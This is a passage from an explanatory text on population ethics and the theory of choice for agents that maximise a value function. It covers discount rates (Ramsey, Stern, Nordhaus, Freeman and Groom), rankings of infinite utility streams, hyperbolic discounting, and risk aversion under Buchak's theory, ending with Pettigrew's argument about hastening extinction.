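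A defender of the average view could refuse to count the past and average only over individuals the agent can still affect. But then agents who share the view can work against each other. Suppose Cara must create either a short life at 0, which will be over before Dan chooses, or a later life at −1, which will not. Dan will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Cara creates the life at 0, Dan will ignore it and create the one person at 6, because his average will then be 6 rather than 5. Cara's average, which includes both lives, will be 3. If she creates the life at −1, Dan will count it and create the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5. Cara therefore creates the life at −1, although both of them would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome. That would have given her an average of 3.75.

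Counting the whole background population also causes problems. When the background average is 0, the average view recommends adding enough people with welfare 1 rather than any given number with welfare 100, which is much like the Repugnant Conclusion. When the background average is positive, it can recommend adding miserable people rather than happy ones. The total view faces only the first of these problems. Others could also exploit an agent that holds the average view. If distant total utilitarians created vast numbers of creatures with welfare near zero and sent the agent proof, it would start to choose as a total utilitarian would.

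One egalitarian theory does not converge in this way. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. With a large background population, it comes to resemble a form of leximin, under which a tiny benefit to a worse-off person can outweigh an enormous benefit to someone slightly better off.

An agent with the average view and one with the total view might therefore both choose Z after learning how many mammals have lived. If they then discovered that those mammals had an average welfare of 2, the agent with the average view would switch to A, while the other would still choose Z.

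## Weighing earlier against later welfare

The comparison of A and Z did not depend on when their inhabitants live. In the formula for V, the date of a life matters only through the discount factor β. Economists usually state this factor as an annual rate of pure time preference, ρ, where β = e^(−ρ). Welfare t years from now therefore has weight e^(−ρt). A β of 1 means a rate of zero, and a β of 0.99 means a rate of about 1 per cent.

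Small discount rates have large effects over long periods. The table shows how many people at a later date count as much as one person today. The last column gives the value of an endless, constant stream of welfare, measured in years of present welfare, which is 1/ρ.

| Rate ρ | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years | Endless stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1,000 years |
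| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 148 | 200 years |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | 1,800 | 3.3 million | 67 years |

At 1.5 per cent, half of the endless stream's value comes from its first 46 years.

### The Ramsey rule

Governments that compare present costs with later benefits usually discount money, and they use a higher rate than ρ because they expect later generations to be richer. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey worked out how the two rates are related. His rule includes the rate of economic growth, which economists write as g. In this section g means that rate, not the curve in V.

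Suppose average consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses in a year, grows at the rate g. After t years it is e^(gt) times its present level. An extra pound matters less to someone who already consumes more, and η measures how quickly its value falls. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra pound falls by η per cent. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Growth therefore multiplies the value of a pound in t years by e^(−ηgt), and pure time preference multiplies it again by e^(−ρt). The product is e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), so the value of a pound falls at an annual rate of:

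r = ρ + ηg

In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a ρ of 0.5 per cent, an η of 1.25 and a g of 1.5 per cent, which give an r of 2.375 per cent before any adjustment for risk. At that rate, a pound in a century is worth about 9 pence today. Pure time preference alone would reduce it to 61 pence, and growth alone to 15 pence.

The growth rate, g, is a matter of fact. The Treasury's guidance had assumed 2 per cent, but the median respondent to a survey by Freeman and Groom expected 1 per cent over the next hundred years. If ρ is 0.5 per cent and η is 1, using the lower figure reduces r from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent and raises the present value of the pound from 8 pence to 22. If people became poorer, g would be negative, and a later pound could be worth more than a present one.

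No forecast of growth determines η or ρ. η depends partly on the fact of how much an extra pound adds to the welfare of a rich or a poor person, and partly on aversion to inequality. A prioritarian will therefore choose a higher η than a utilitarian who agrees with her about how much people benefit from money. Freeman and Groom recommend the same figure, 1.25, for comparing gains to rich and poor people who are alive at the same time.

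### Extinction risk in the discount rate

The economist Nicholas Stern discounted future welfare at 0.1 per cent a year in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. He saw no reason to give welfare less weight just because it comes later. The 0.1 per cent represented the chance that humanity would become extinct in any given year.

Extinction risk and pure time preference are easy to confuse because they have the same mathematical form. If the annual risk of extinction is h, the probability that anyone is alive in t years is e^(−ht), so the expected welfare at that date shrinks exactly as it would under pure time preference. In the formula for V, however, h belongs in the probabilities p_s, where evidence can change it. Freeman and Groom calculate that an annual risk of 0.1 per cent means a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century, and that the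 1 per cent once cited in the British guidance means a 63 per cent chance. They also calculate that the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that humanity had about an even chance of surviving the century implies an annual risk of 0.7 per cent.

Suppose two agents both believe that the annual risk of extinction, h, is 0.1 per cent. The first has a rate of pure time preference, ρ, of zero. The second's designers wanted to allow for extinction, so they also set its ρ to 0.1 per cent. The first agent values an endless stream of welfare as much as 1,000 undiscounted years of it. The second discounts at a combined 0.2 per cent, so it values the stream at 500 years. A project that permanently halved the risk would be worth another 1,000 years of welfare to the first agent but only 167 to the second. If research showed that the risk was far smaller than they believed, both would lower h, but the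 second would still give a life in 1,000 years at most 37 per cent of the weight of a life today.

A different confusion helped to support the British figure of 1 per cent. About 1 per cent of the population dies each year, but other people replace them, so these deaths are not a reason to give society's future welfare less weight. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same welfare in every year, one in which everyone dies at 65 and one in which everyone dies at 70. A rate based on individual deaths would give future welfare less weight in the first society, merely because different people would enjoy it. Freeman and Groom recommend excluding both kinds of death from ρ.

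### Arguments for a rate of zero

Henry Sidgwick held that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In 1948 the economist Roy Harrod described pure time preference as "a polite expression for rapacity".

The argument against discounting later welfare extends impartiality from people to dates. If it makes no difference which of two people is better off, it is hard to see why it should matter when they live in different centuries. A positive discount rate can also have startling results. Someone in 1026 who discounted welfare at 1.5 per cent a year would have saved one contemporary rather than nearly 3 million people alive in 2026.

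Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the usual reasons for discounting concern things that are only correlated with time. Distant effects are often less certain, and later people may be richer. But some distant effects, such as the dangers of long-lived nuclear waste, are nearly certain, and some later people may be poor. An agent that accounts for uncertainty in p_s and for wealth in η and g need not also discount for time itself. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?*. He thinks discount rates there are at best a poor proxy for the considerations they are meant to represent.

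Positive rates also allow earlier generations to use up what later ones need. Freeman and Groom plot the consumption path that maximises the discounted sum in an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource. At rates of both 1 and 3 per cent, consumption eventually falls towards zero, even though the economy could have sustained a constant level for ever. The lower rate only delays the decline. They conclude that anyone who wants to guarantee later generations a minimum should impose it directly rather than rely on a low ρ.

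### Arguments for a positive rate

If later welfare counts fully and investments keep growing, the present generation may have to save almost everything it earns. In an economy where all income comes from capital that yields 4 per cent a year, saving more is worthwhile whenever this return exceeds r. The best growth rate of consumption, g, therefore satisfies 4% = ρ + ηg. Capital must grow at the same rate, which requires people to save g/4% of their income. The table shows the result.

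| | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| η = 2 | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| η = 3 | 32.5% | 20.8% |

The economist Partha Dasgupta has objected that very low discount rates can require a generation to live on 2.5 per cent of its income so that its richer descendants can be richer still, a sacrifice few people believe it must make. The example exaggerates the problem, because in a real economy new technology produces some growth without extra saving. It also shows that a higher η, which means greater aversion to inequality, solves most of the problem. Someone who thinks the sacrifice excessive because the beneficiaries would be so much richer has a reason to be more averse to inequality, not to give later welfare less weight.

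Parfit's other answer was that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones. This limits duty without making later welfare less valuable. The political philosopher Paul Kelleher has similarly proposed keeping ρ at zero and checking separately whether a policy requires too much sacrifice from the present generation. Freeman and Groom worry that governments might not carry out this check reliably, and a small positive rate could then serve as a rough safeguard. An agent that acts only on V also lacks a separate check.

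Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate by arguing that people may favour their own generation to some degree. He quoted Rabbi Hillel's question, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" Many people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, but a constant rate expresses that belief poorly. At 1.5 per cent, people 1,000 years from now count about 4.5 times as much as people 1,100 years from now, although nobody alive today has a closer relationship with the earlier group.

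Applying a discount rate only between generations creates problems too. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that the rates within and between generations must be the same to avoid very counterintuitive results. Suppose we discount benefits to people born after today but not later benefits to people already alive. If the same medicine cures a baby born yesterday and a baby born tomorrow on the same day 60 years from now, curing the one born yesterday would count for more. The article suggests that both rates could plausibly be zero.

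Freeman and Groom offer a simpler case for a positive rate. With no growth or risk, an agent with a ρ of zero is indifferent between a hospital that opens now and an identical one that opens in 140 years, or in 1,000. Most officials would surely build it now. But at 0.5 per cent, one hospital today is worth about the same as two in 140 years, and Freeman and Groom think the choice between those is obvious too. They don't regard either example as decisive. The preference for building now may also come partly from doubts that anyone will keep a promise to open a hospital in 2166, even though the example assumes no risk.

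### Stern and Nordhaus

Stern's review called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is one of the best-known models of climate and the economy, thought policy should start gently and become stricter over time. Much of the disagreement came from the discount rate.

| | ρ | η | g | r | Present value of £1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
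| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £247 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4 billion |

Damage a century from now therefore counts about 60 times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. Better forecasts could remove only a small part of this difference. If both men expected growth of 2 per cent, Stern's rate would rise to 2.1 per cent and his figure would fall to £122 billion, still 30 times Nordhaus's. If Stern also adopted Nordhaus's ρ, his figure would fall to £30 billion, and the remaining gap would come from η.

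Stern chose his values mainly by ethical argument, whereas Nordhaus chose his so that the model would match the returns people earn on capital. Nordhaus compared himself to a marine biologist, who can study what fish eat without judging whether their habits are fair. The values in DICE have since moved part of the way towards Stern's. Freeman and Groom report that the 2023 version has a ρ of 1 per cent and an η of 1.5, again with market returns as a guide.

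### Whether interest rates are evidence

Nordhaus rearranges the Ramsey rule to infer time preference from the market interest rate, as ρ = r − ηg. If r is 4 per cent and growth is 2 per cent, then ρ is 2 per cent when η is 1 and zero when η is 2. The same interest rate is compatible with both Ramsey's view and considerable impatience, so an economist has to settle one value parameter before inferring the other.

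It also isn't clear which interest rate to use. Freeman and Groom describe a calibration similar to Nordhaus's that treats risk differently, so it matches a safe return of 1 per cent with a ρ of 1.5 per cent. Safe rates also vary a great deal over time. For much of the 2010s and early 2020s, British government bonds had negative yields after inflation, which Freeman and Groom attribute largely to purchases by the Bank of England and to rules that made pension funds buy bonds. Inferring ρ from these yields would let a central bank's bond purchases change the weight given to future people, though such purchases are a poor reason to change it. With a yield of −1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent and an η of 1, the inferred ρ would be −2 per cent, so later welfare would count for more than present welfare.

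Even a perfect estimate of impatience would describe only people who take part in markets, which excludes those not yet born. Living people's savings may not fully express their concern for the future either. The economist Frikk Nesje points out that someone who saves for her own grandchildren also benefits anyone else who cares about them, but has no reason to take this into account. In his example, if concern for other families' descendants adds only 10 to 20 per cent to the concern that people's saving reveals, the best discount rate is 20 to 40 per cent lower than a Nordhaus-style rate.

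People can also be extremely impatient in their private choices. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a mean annual discount rate of about 33 per cent among adults, compared with about 5 per cent in models of the whole economy. People seem much more patient when researchers ask them to choose on behalf of society. Such studies often find rates of about 1 per cent or less, according to Freeman and Groom, although a recent one found about 4 per cent.

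Interest rates are good evidence of what the present can do for the future. Suppose £1 million spent today would prevent £5 million of damage in a century. At Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent, the benefit is worth £1.2 million today, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. But if the money could earn 4 per cent for a century, it would grow to about £55 million, and later people might prefer to have that. An agent with a ρ of zero would prefer it too, provided someone really will keep the money invested and hand it over. This gives Stern's followers a strong reason to pay attention to markets, even without pure time preference.

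### What experts recommend

Economists agree more about r than about its parts. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts. The median recommended rate was 2 per cent, which more than three-quarters of the experts considered acceptable. The mean was 2.27 per cent, and answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. Over 90 per cent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

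Their answers about ρ had a mean of 1.1 per cent, a median of 0.5 per cent and a most common value of zero. One life today is worth 1 life in 1,000 years at the most common value, 148 at the median and about 60,000 at the mean. Experts can agree on r and still disagree about ρ. With growth of 1 per cent, one expert might reach an r of 2 per cent with a ρ of zero and an η of 2, and another with a ρ of 1 per cent and an η of 1. They would approve the same projects for as long as growth continued at that rate. If growth stopped, the first would discount at zero and the second at 1 per cent.

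Freeman and Groom report that philosophers surveyed in 2023 gave a median ρ of zero and a mean of 0.9 per cent. In Freeman and Groom's own 2026 survey, 68 people recommended a value. The median was again 0.5 per cent, but only 0.1 per cent among the nine people they had invited as experts. Published estimates of the damage from carbon emissions tend to use a higher ρ than these medians. *Meta-emulation* (2025) calculates that adopting the time preferences of the experts in the 2018 survey would raise the median estimate by $21 per tonne of carbon.

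Freeman and Groom recommended 0.5 per cent partly because it was the median in both surveys. The two results are not entirely independent, because one respondent in 2026 defended 0.5 per cent by pointing out that it had been the median in 2018. A government can learn from such a survey which values informed people find reasonable, and it may have good democratic reasons to choose a value near the middle. Whether the middle is close to the correct rate depends on how well the respondents judge moral questions, which the survey did not measure.

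### Futures without end

A discount rate of zero causes a mathematical problem if the future never ends. Total welfare is infinite whether every year contains 1 unit or 2, so an agent that compares totals cannot prefer the better future. Any positive rate removes the problem. At 0.1 per cent, the two futures are worth 1,000 and 2,000 units.

One way to keep a discount rate of zero is to compare running totals. The overtaking criterion ranks one future above another if, from some date onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It correctly ranks 2 units a year above 1. But it cannot rank a future with welfare of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on against one with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, because the first future's lead keeps returning to zero. Another criterion ranks one future above another if the first has the higher discounted total at every sufficiently low positive rate. It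 ranks 1, 0, 1, 0 above 0, 1, 0, 1, but it cannot rank some other pairs.

Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that some natural conditions on a ranking of endless streams force the rate to be positive. One of them, stationarity, requires that if two streams begin with the same year, removing that year and moving everything else a year earlier doesn't change which is better. In *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) give an intuitive explanation of why this conflicts with equal treatment. If the ranking is sensitive to the present, less sensitivity remains for everything that follows. Suppose this year determines 1 per cent of a stream's value and the rest of the stream determines the other 99 per cent. By stationarity, next year determines 1 per cent of that 99 per cent, the following year 1 per cent of what then remains, and so on. The weights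 fall by 1 per cent a year, as they do when β is 0.99.

Dropping stationarity doesn't make full impartiality easy to achieve. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, considers rankings that compare every pair of endless streams, without cycles, and meet two further conditions. Swapping the welfare of any two generations must make no difference, and a stream must be better if it is better for every generation. Several theorems limit such rankings:

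- Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that they cannot be continuous, so arbitrarily small changes in welfare can lead to abrupt changes in the ranking.
- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no utility function can represent them, at least if a stream must also be better when it is better for some generations and worse for none.
- Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that they do exist, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice. This axiom lets mathematicians assume that they can pick one item from each of infinitely many collections without giving a rule for picking.
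- Zame proved that the reliance on this axiom is unavoidable, and that nobody can write down an explicit definition and prove that it produces such a ranking.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, also concluded, by another route, that an impartial ranking of this kind is either incomplete or has no explicit description. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that some of these rankings place one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. This refuted Zame's claim that they must treat almost all pairs as equally good, though in a correction to his paper they confirm that his other theorems stand. An impartial ranking could therefore settle nearly every comparison, but no designer could program it.

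These theorems are a serious problem for an agent that must have a utility function and might face an endless future. They are a weak argument for any particular discount rate, because even a ρ of one part in a trillion makes the sums finite. A constant risk of extinction makes the expected total finite even if ρ is zero. If that risk, h, is 0.1 per cent a year, a stream of 1 unit a year has an expected total of 1,000. But if the agent gives even a tiny probability to a future that never ends, the expected total is infinite again.

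### Disagreeing with one's later self

The weight e^(−ρt) is exponential, so it never makes an agent reverse its plans. But people often seem to discount hyperbolically, so that the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A common formula for this hyperbolic weight is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

Suppose a government is choosing between a project that will produce 100 units of welfare in 50 years and one that will produce 150 units in 60 years. With hyperbolic weights and a k of 0.1, the earlier benefit is worth 100/6, or about 17, and the later one 150/7, or about 21, so the government plans the later project. After 50 years, the earlier benefit is immediate and worth 100, while the later one is ten years away and worth 75. The government will then switch to the earlier project if it still can, and it would have done so at any time during the preceding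 ten years.

With exponential weights, the comparison stays the same however far away the benefits are. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the later benefit is worth 1.29 times as much as the earlier one, so the government waits. At 5 per cent, it is worth 0.91 times as much, so the government takes the earlier one.

Some economists think governments should discount hyperbolically if the public does, because replacing people's actual preferences with a neater formula is itself a value judgement. Freeman and Groom reply that the evidence mostly concerns small private choices over hours, days or months, which differ greatly from public choices over generations. Critics of high discount rates might welcome the greater weight that hyperbolic discounting gives to the distant future. With a k of 0.1, a life in 1,000 years has about 1 per cent of the weight of a life today, which is more than 30,000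 times the weight it would have at an exponential rate of 1.5 per cent.

A falling discount rate can also result from disagreement. If one person's ρ is zero and another's is 3 per cent, the average of their weights falls at 1.5 per cent a year at first, but at only 0.14 per cent after a century, because by then the impatient person's weight is close to zero. The economist Martin Weitzman used this reasoning in 2001 to derive a falling rate from the opinions of 2,160 economists with doctorates. A planner who averages the two people's weights again each year, starting from the present, will disagree with its earlier plans. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) notes this danger for planners who combine different discount rates.

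The disagreement arises because the weights depend on how far a benefit is from the present, and that distance changes as time passes. A planner that measured the distance from a fixed year would avoid it, whatever pattern the weights followed. The government with hyperbolic weights would gain, by its present standards, from fixing its weights for every calendar year now. If it did so in 2026, a benefit in 2076 would still have a sixth of the weight of one in 2026 when 2076 arrived.

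## Attitudes to risk

The government choosing between two projects knew what each would deliver, but agents usually know only the chances of each outcome. Suppose an agent must choose between a future certain to be worth 50 in total and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0. The gamble has an expected value of 60, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it, but many people would take the certain future.

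Risk aversion means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one whose average value is the same or higher. People use the term for three different things, only one of which is a matter of fact.

### Three reasons to play safe

One reason to avoid a gamble is that extra resources often do less and less good. Suppose the choice is between 50 doses of a medicine for certain and a 60 per cent chance of 100 doses, and each patient treated gains 1 unit of welfare. If only 60 people are ill, the last 40 doses are useless, so the gamble's expected welfare is 0.6 × 60 = 36. An agent with no aversion to risk as such would take the certain 50. In the formula for V, u_i already includes these diminishing returns. An agent that miscounted the patients could correct the error by learning more. Diminishing returns can't explain a preference for the certain future in the original case, where the numbers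 already measure value.

A second reason to prefer the certain future is that the agent may apply a curve φ that flattens as total value rises. If φ is a square root, the certain future is worth √50, or 7.07, and the gamble is worth 0.6 × √100, or 6. The agent still maximises an expectation, but good futures count for less than their full value.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a third in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her theory leaves the values of outcomes alone and lets an agent give extra weight to the worse ones. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, treats attitudes to risk as a component of rational choice alongside utilities and probabilities. The risk-weighted expected utility of a prospect is:

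REU = Σ_x [ r(P(≥ x)) − r(P(> x)) ] · x

In this formula, x stands for each value the prospect might have, P(≥ x) is the probability of getting at least x, and P(> x) is the probability of getting more than x. The risk function r rises continuously, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the bracket is the probability of x, and the rule gives the expected value. If r(p) = p², the gamble's good outcome gets a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.6, and its bad outcome gets 0.64 instead of 0.4, so the gamble is worth 36.

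One can also read the formula as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) uses an example with a 30 per cent chance of 3, a 30 per cent chance of 5 and a 40 per cent chance of 6. The agent is sure of at least 3, with a 70 per cent chance of 2 more and a 40 per cent chance of a further 1. The expected value is 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.8. With r(p) = p², the two improvements get less weight and the total is 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14.

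| Rule | Certain future | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 | 60 | Gamble |
| φ = square root | 7.07 | 6 | Certain future |
| r(p) = p² | 50 | 36 | Certain future |

Exact probabilities do not determine which rule the agent should use. The expected-value rule favours the gamble when the chance of success is above 50 per cent, but both cautious rules require a chance above about 71 per cent.

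The two cautious rules agree here only because nothing else exists. Suppose the rest of the world contains 44 units of value whatever the agent does. The agent with the square root compares √94, or 9.70, with 0.6 × √144 + 0.4 × √44, or 9.85, and takes the gamble. The agent with Buchak's rule compares 94 with 80 and still refuses the gamble. In a world of billions of people, the square-root curve is almost straight over a range of 100 units, so the agent that uses it would take nearly the same small gambles as one that maximises expected value.

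### The Allais preferences

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known argument against expected utility theory in 1953. A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Allais's four gambles by what happens in each of three events.

| Gamble | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OK | OK | OK |
| 2 | OK | Good | Bad |
| 3 | Bad | OK | OK |
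| 4 | Bad | Good | Bad |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it guarantees an acceptable outcome, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a much better prize seems worth a slightly lower chance of winning. No utilities can produce both preferences. Within each pair, the outcome in the 89 per cent column is the same, so it cancels out. Preferring gamble 1 then requires 0.11 · u(OK) to be greater than 0.10 · u(Good) + 0.01 · u(Bad), while preferring gamble 4 requires it to be smaller. Changing φ doesn't help, because it only replaces one set of utilities with another.

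Buchak's rule allows both preferences. If Bad, OK and Good are worth 0, 50 and 100, and r(p) = p², the four gambles are worth 50, 49.5, 0.6 and 1.

The Allais preferences violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an event that gives two options the same outcome should make no difference to which is better. The independence axiom is the equivalent for probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem depends on it. The argument for both is that the choice between gambles 1 and 2 matters only if the 89 per cent event doesn't happen. In that case, the choice is between an OK outcome for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of a Good one, and the same is true of gambles 3 and 4. It is hard to see why an event that didn't happen should affect the comparison.

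A defender of Buchak can answer that the guarantee belongs to gamble 1 as a whole, so looking at one column at a time misses it. A person who cares more about securing a good worst outcome than a good best one has a reason to value that guarantee. But *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) objects to any departure from expected utility on the ground that the agent's preferences no longer match her estimates of how valuable her options are.

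Others try to keep both the preferences and the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, as Broome did with unfair treatment. Someone who ends up with Bad after gamble 2 gave up a guaranteed OK, and her regret may make the outcome worse than Bad in gamble 4. If so, the regret belongs in u_i, and the choice involves no special attitude to risk. This strategy works less well when an agent chooses for people who will never learn what the alternatives were. Buchak rejects both the strategy and the claim that the preferences are irrational.

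Showing that many people have these preferences can't settle the dispute. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, distinguishes using Savage's axioms to describe what people choose from using them to recommend what people should choose. Surveys could refute the descriptions without refuting the recommendations.

### The price of breaking the axiom

An agent with Buchak's rule may refuse free information. Suppose it is choosing between gambles 1 and 2, and someone offers to tell it first whether the 89 per cent event will happen. If it learns that the event won't happen, gamble 2 gives it a 10 in 11 chance of 100. With r(p) = p², that is worth about 83, so the agent will choose it over a certain 50. Because the agent foresees this, it treats accepting the information as choosing gamble 2, which is worth 49.5. Choosing gamble 1 without the information is worth 50, so the agent would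 give up a little value to avoid being told. An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to do this when the information affects only its own choice. Buchak defends the refusal by arguing that even free information carries some risk of misleading the agent.

Another problem arises when an agent faces several gambles. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 species. Another will show her 100 if the winter migration hasn't started and none if it has, which she thinks equally likely. If she is even slightly risk-averse, she chooses the 49. The next day she can choose between another certain 49 and a reserve with 100 species if the migration *has* started and none if it hasn't. She again chooses the 49, for a total of 98, although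 taking both gambles would have shown her 100 for certain.

Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and take the two gambles. If she doesn't know, he thinks her loss is no more embarrassing than that of an expected utility maximiser who receives new evidence between two bets and ends up with a pair that loses money whatever happens. The comparison is imperfect, since Sheila's opinion about the migration never changes, but it does show that a sure loss over time need not be a sign of irrationality.

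Buchak's rule also penalises mixing equally good options. With r(p) = p², a guaranteed 36 is as good as a 60 per cent chance of 100. If a coin decides between them, the agent has a 30 per cent chance of 100, a 50 per cent chance of 36 and a 20 per cent chance of 0. This prospect is worth only 28.8, although the agent doesn't mind which option the coin selects. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, think no existing theory handles risk adequately, because expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences and the theories designed to permit them have other faults.

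### Small stakes and large ones

Another argument is about using curves like φ to explain ordinary caution about money. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. If such a curve explains this, winning $110 must add less utility than losing $100 takes away. An extra dollar when she is $110 richer is then worth at most 10/11 of an extra dollar when she is $100 poorer. The same holds at every higher level of wealth, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh with every $210 she gains. After she has gained $2,100, it is at most 39 per cent of what it was.

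When a utility curve flattens this quickly, even enormous winnings add little utility. The economist Matthew Rabin calculated in 2000 that someone with such a curve must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes this result, Rabin's calibration theorem, as strong evidence that curved utilities can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

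Buchak's rule avoids this result. If r gives an even chance a weight of 0.47, the small bet is worth 0.47 × 110 − 0.53 × 100 = −1.3, and the person refuses it. But she would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,200, which is worth 0.47 × 1,200 − 0.53 × 1,000 = 34.

Rabin's theorem shows that an agent whose φ makes it cautious about small stakes at every level of wealth must also be absurdly cautious about large ones. This doesn't prove that φ should be straight, since an agent could accept the $110 bet with a φ that barely bends over small amounts.

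### Averages and single choices

The oldest defence of expected value is that following it gives better results in the long run. If an agent faces the original choice 100 times and the gambles are independent, taking every gamble gives an expected total of 6,000, while taking the certain option every time gives 5,000. The chance that the gambles yield less than 5,000 is under 2 per cent. An agent that considers the whole series at once will take the gambles even with r(p) = p², which values them at about 5,720. It will also take them if φ is a square root, which values the gambles at about 77.4 and the certain option at about 70.7.

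This defence assumes that good and bad luck will largely cancel out. If one event settles all 100 cases together, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of 10,000 and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. The expected value is still 6,000, but both cautious agents refuse the gamble. The agent with r(p) = p² values it at only 3,600, less than the certain 5,000. The agent with square-root utility assigns it a utility of 60, against 70.7 for the certain 5,000.

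A defender of expected value can argue that agents make many decisions and should treat each as part of a policy for all of them. That is a good reason for an investor or a hospital to accept small independent risks. The argument is much weaker when one decision is far larger than the rest or determines whether there will be any others. A decision that fixes everyone's future is made only once, so the long-run average gives the agent little reason to ignore the 40 per cent chance of nothing.

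### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew applied Buchak's rule to human extinction. Many philosophers argue that preventing extinction has enormous expected value, because the future could contain so many happy lives. But it could also contain a vast number of miserable ones, so Pettigrew argues that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may do better, by its own standards, to hasten extinction than to prevent it.

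He assumes that value is total human pleasure minus pain, and that the greatest pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. In each of the long futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. He published two sets of figures in 2022, the second in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

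| Future | Value, January | Chance, January | Value, August | Chance, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 10^6 | 10^19 | 1 in 10^5 |
| Middling | 10^13 | The rest | 10^11 | The rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10^9 | −10^19 | 1 in 10^7 |

A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. In the January version, the fund lowers the probability of extinction by 6 in 10^10. It raises the probability of the long happy future by 3 in 10^10, the middling one by 2 in 10^10 and the long miserable one by 1 in 10^10. The foundation raises the probability of extinction by 6 in 10^10 and lowers that of each other outcome by 2 in 10^10. The fund has the highest expected value, about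 2 billion units more than doing nothing.

Pettigrew then sets r(p) = p^1.5, a moderately cautious function under which an even chance of 100 is worth about 35. The fund is now worth 9.9785 × 10^12, doing nothing 9.9800 × 10^12 and the foundation 9.9830 × 10^12, which reverses the earlier order. This happens because the long miserable future has a weight of about 1.5 × 10^−9 and the long happy one a weight of about 1.0 × 10^−9, even though the happy one is a thousand times more probable.

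The January result generously assumes that the foundation takes equal amounts of probability from the happy and miserable futures. This removes a fifth of the chance of long misery but only one part in 5,000 of the chance of long happiness. If the foundation instead cut the chances of all three surviving futures by the same proportion, doing nothing would rank above the foundation on the same figures.

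In August, Pettigrew made the changes proportional, with each charity shifting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the calculation still favours the foundation when r(p) = p^1.5. Pettigrew found that this result holds for different initial chances of extinction and different sizes of shift. It fails if the happy future is more than roughly 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad. With an exponent of 1.6, which represents slightly more caution, that limit rises to about 8.

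The result also depends on the value of the middling future, which is by far the most likely. Its August value of 10^11 equals ten excellent years for each of 10 billion people. If it were worth more than about 7 × 10^11, or 70 such years, an agent with r(p) = p^1.5 would prefer the fund. The January value was well above that. A person could share Pettigrew's attitude to risk and his fear of a miserable future, and still support preventing extinction because she expects the middling future to be reasonably good.

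Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He hopes the argument is wrong but says he can't find the mistake, and he presents the argument as a reason to think harder about risk in moral decisions.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

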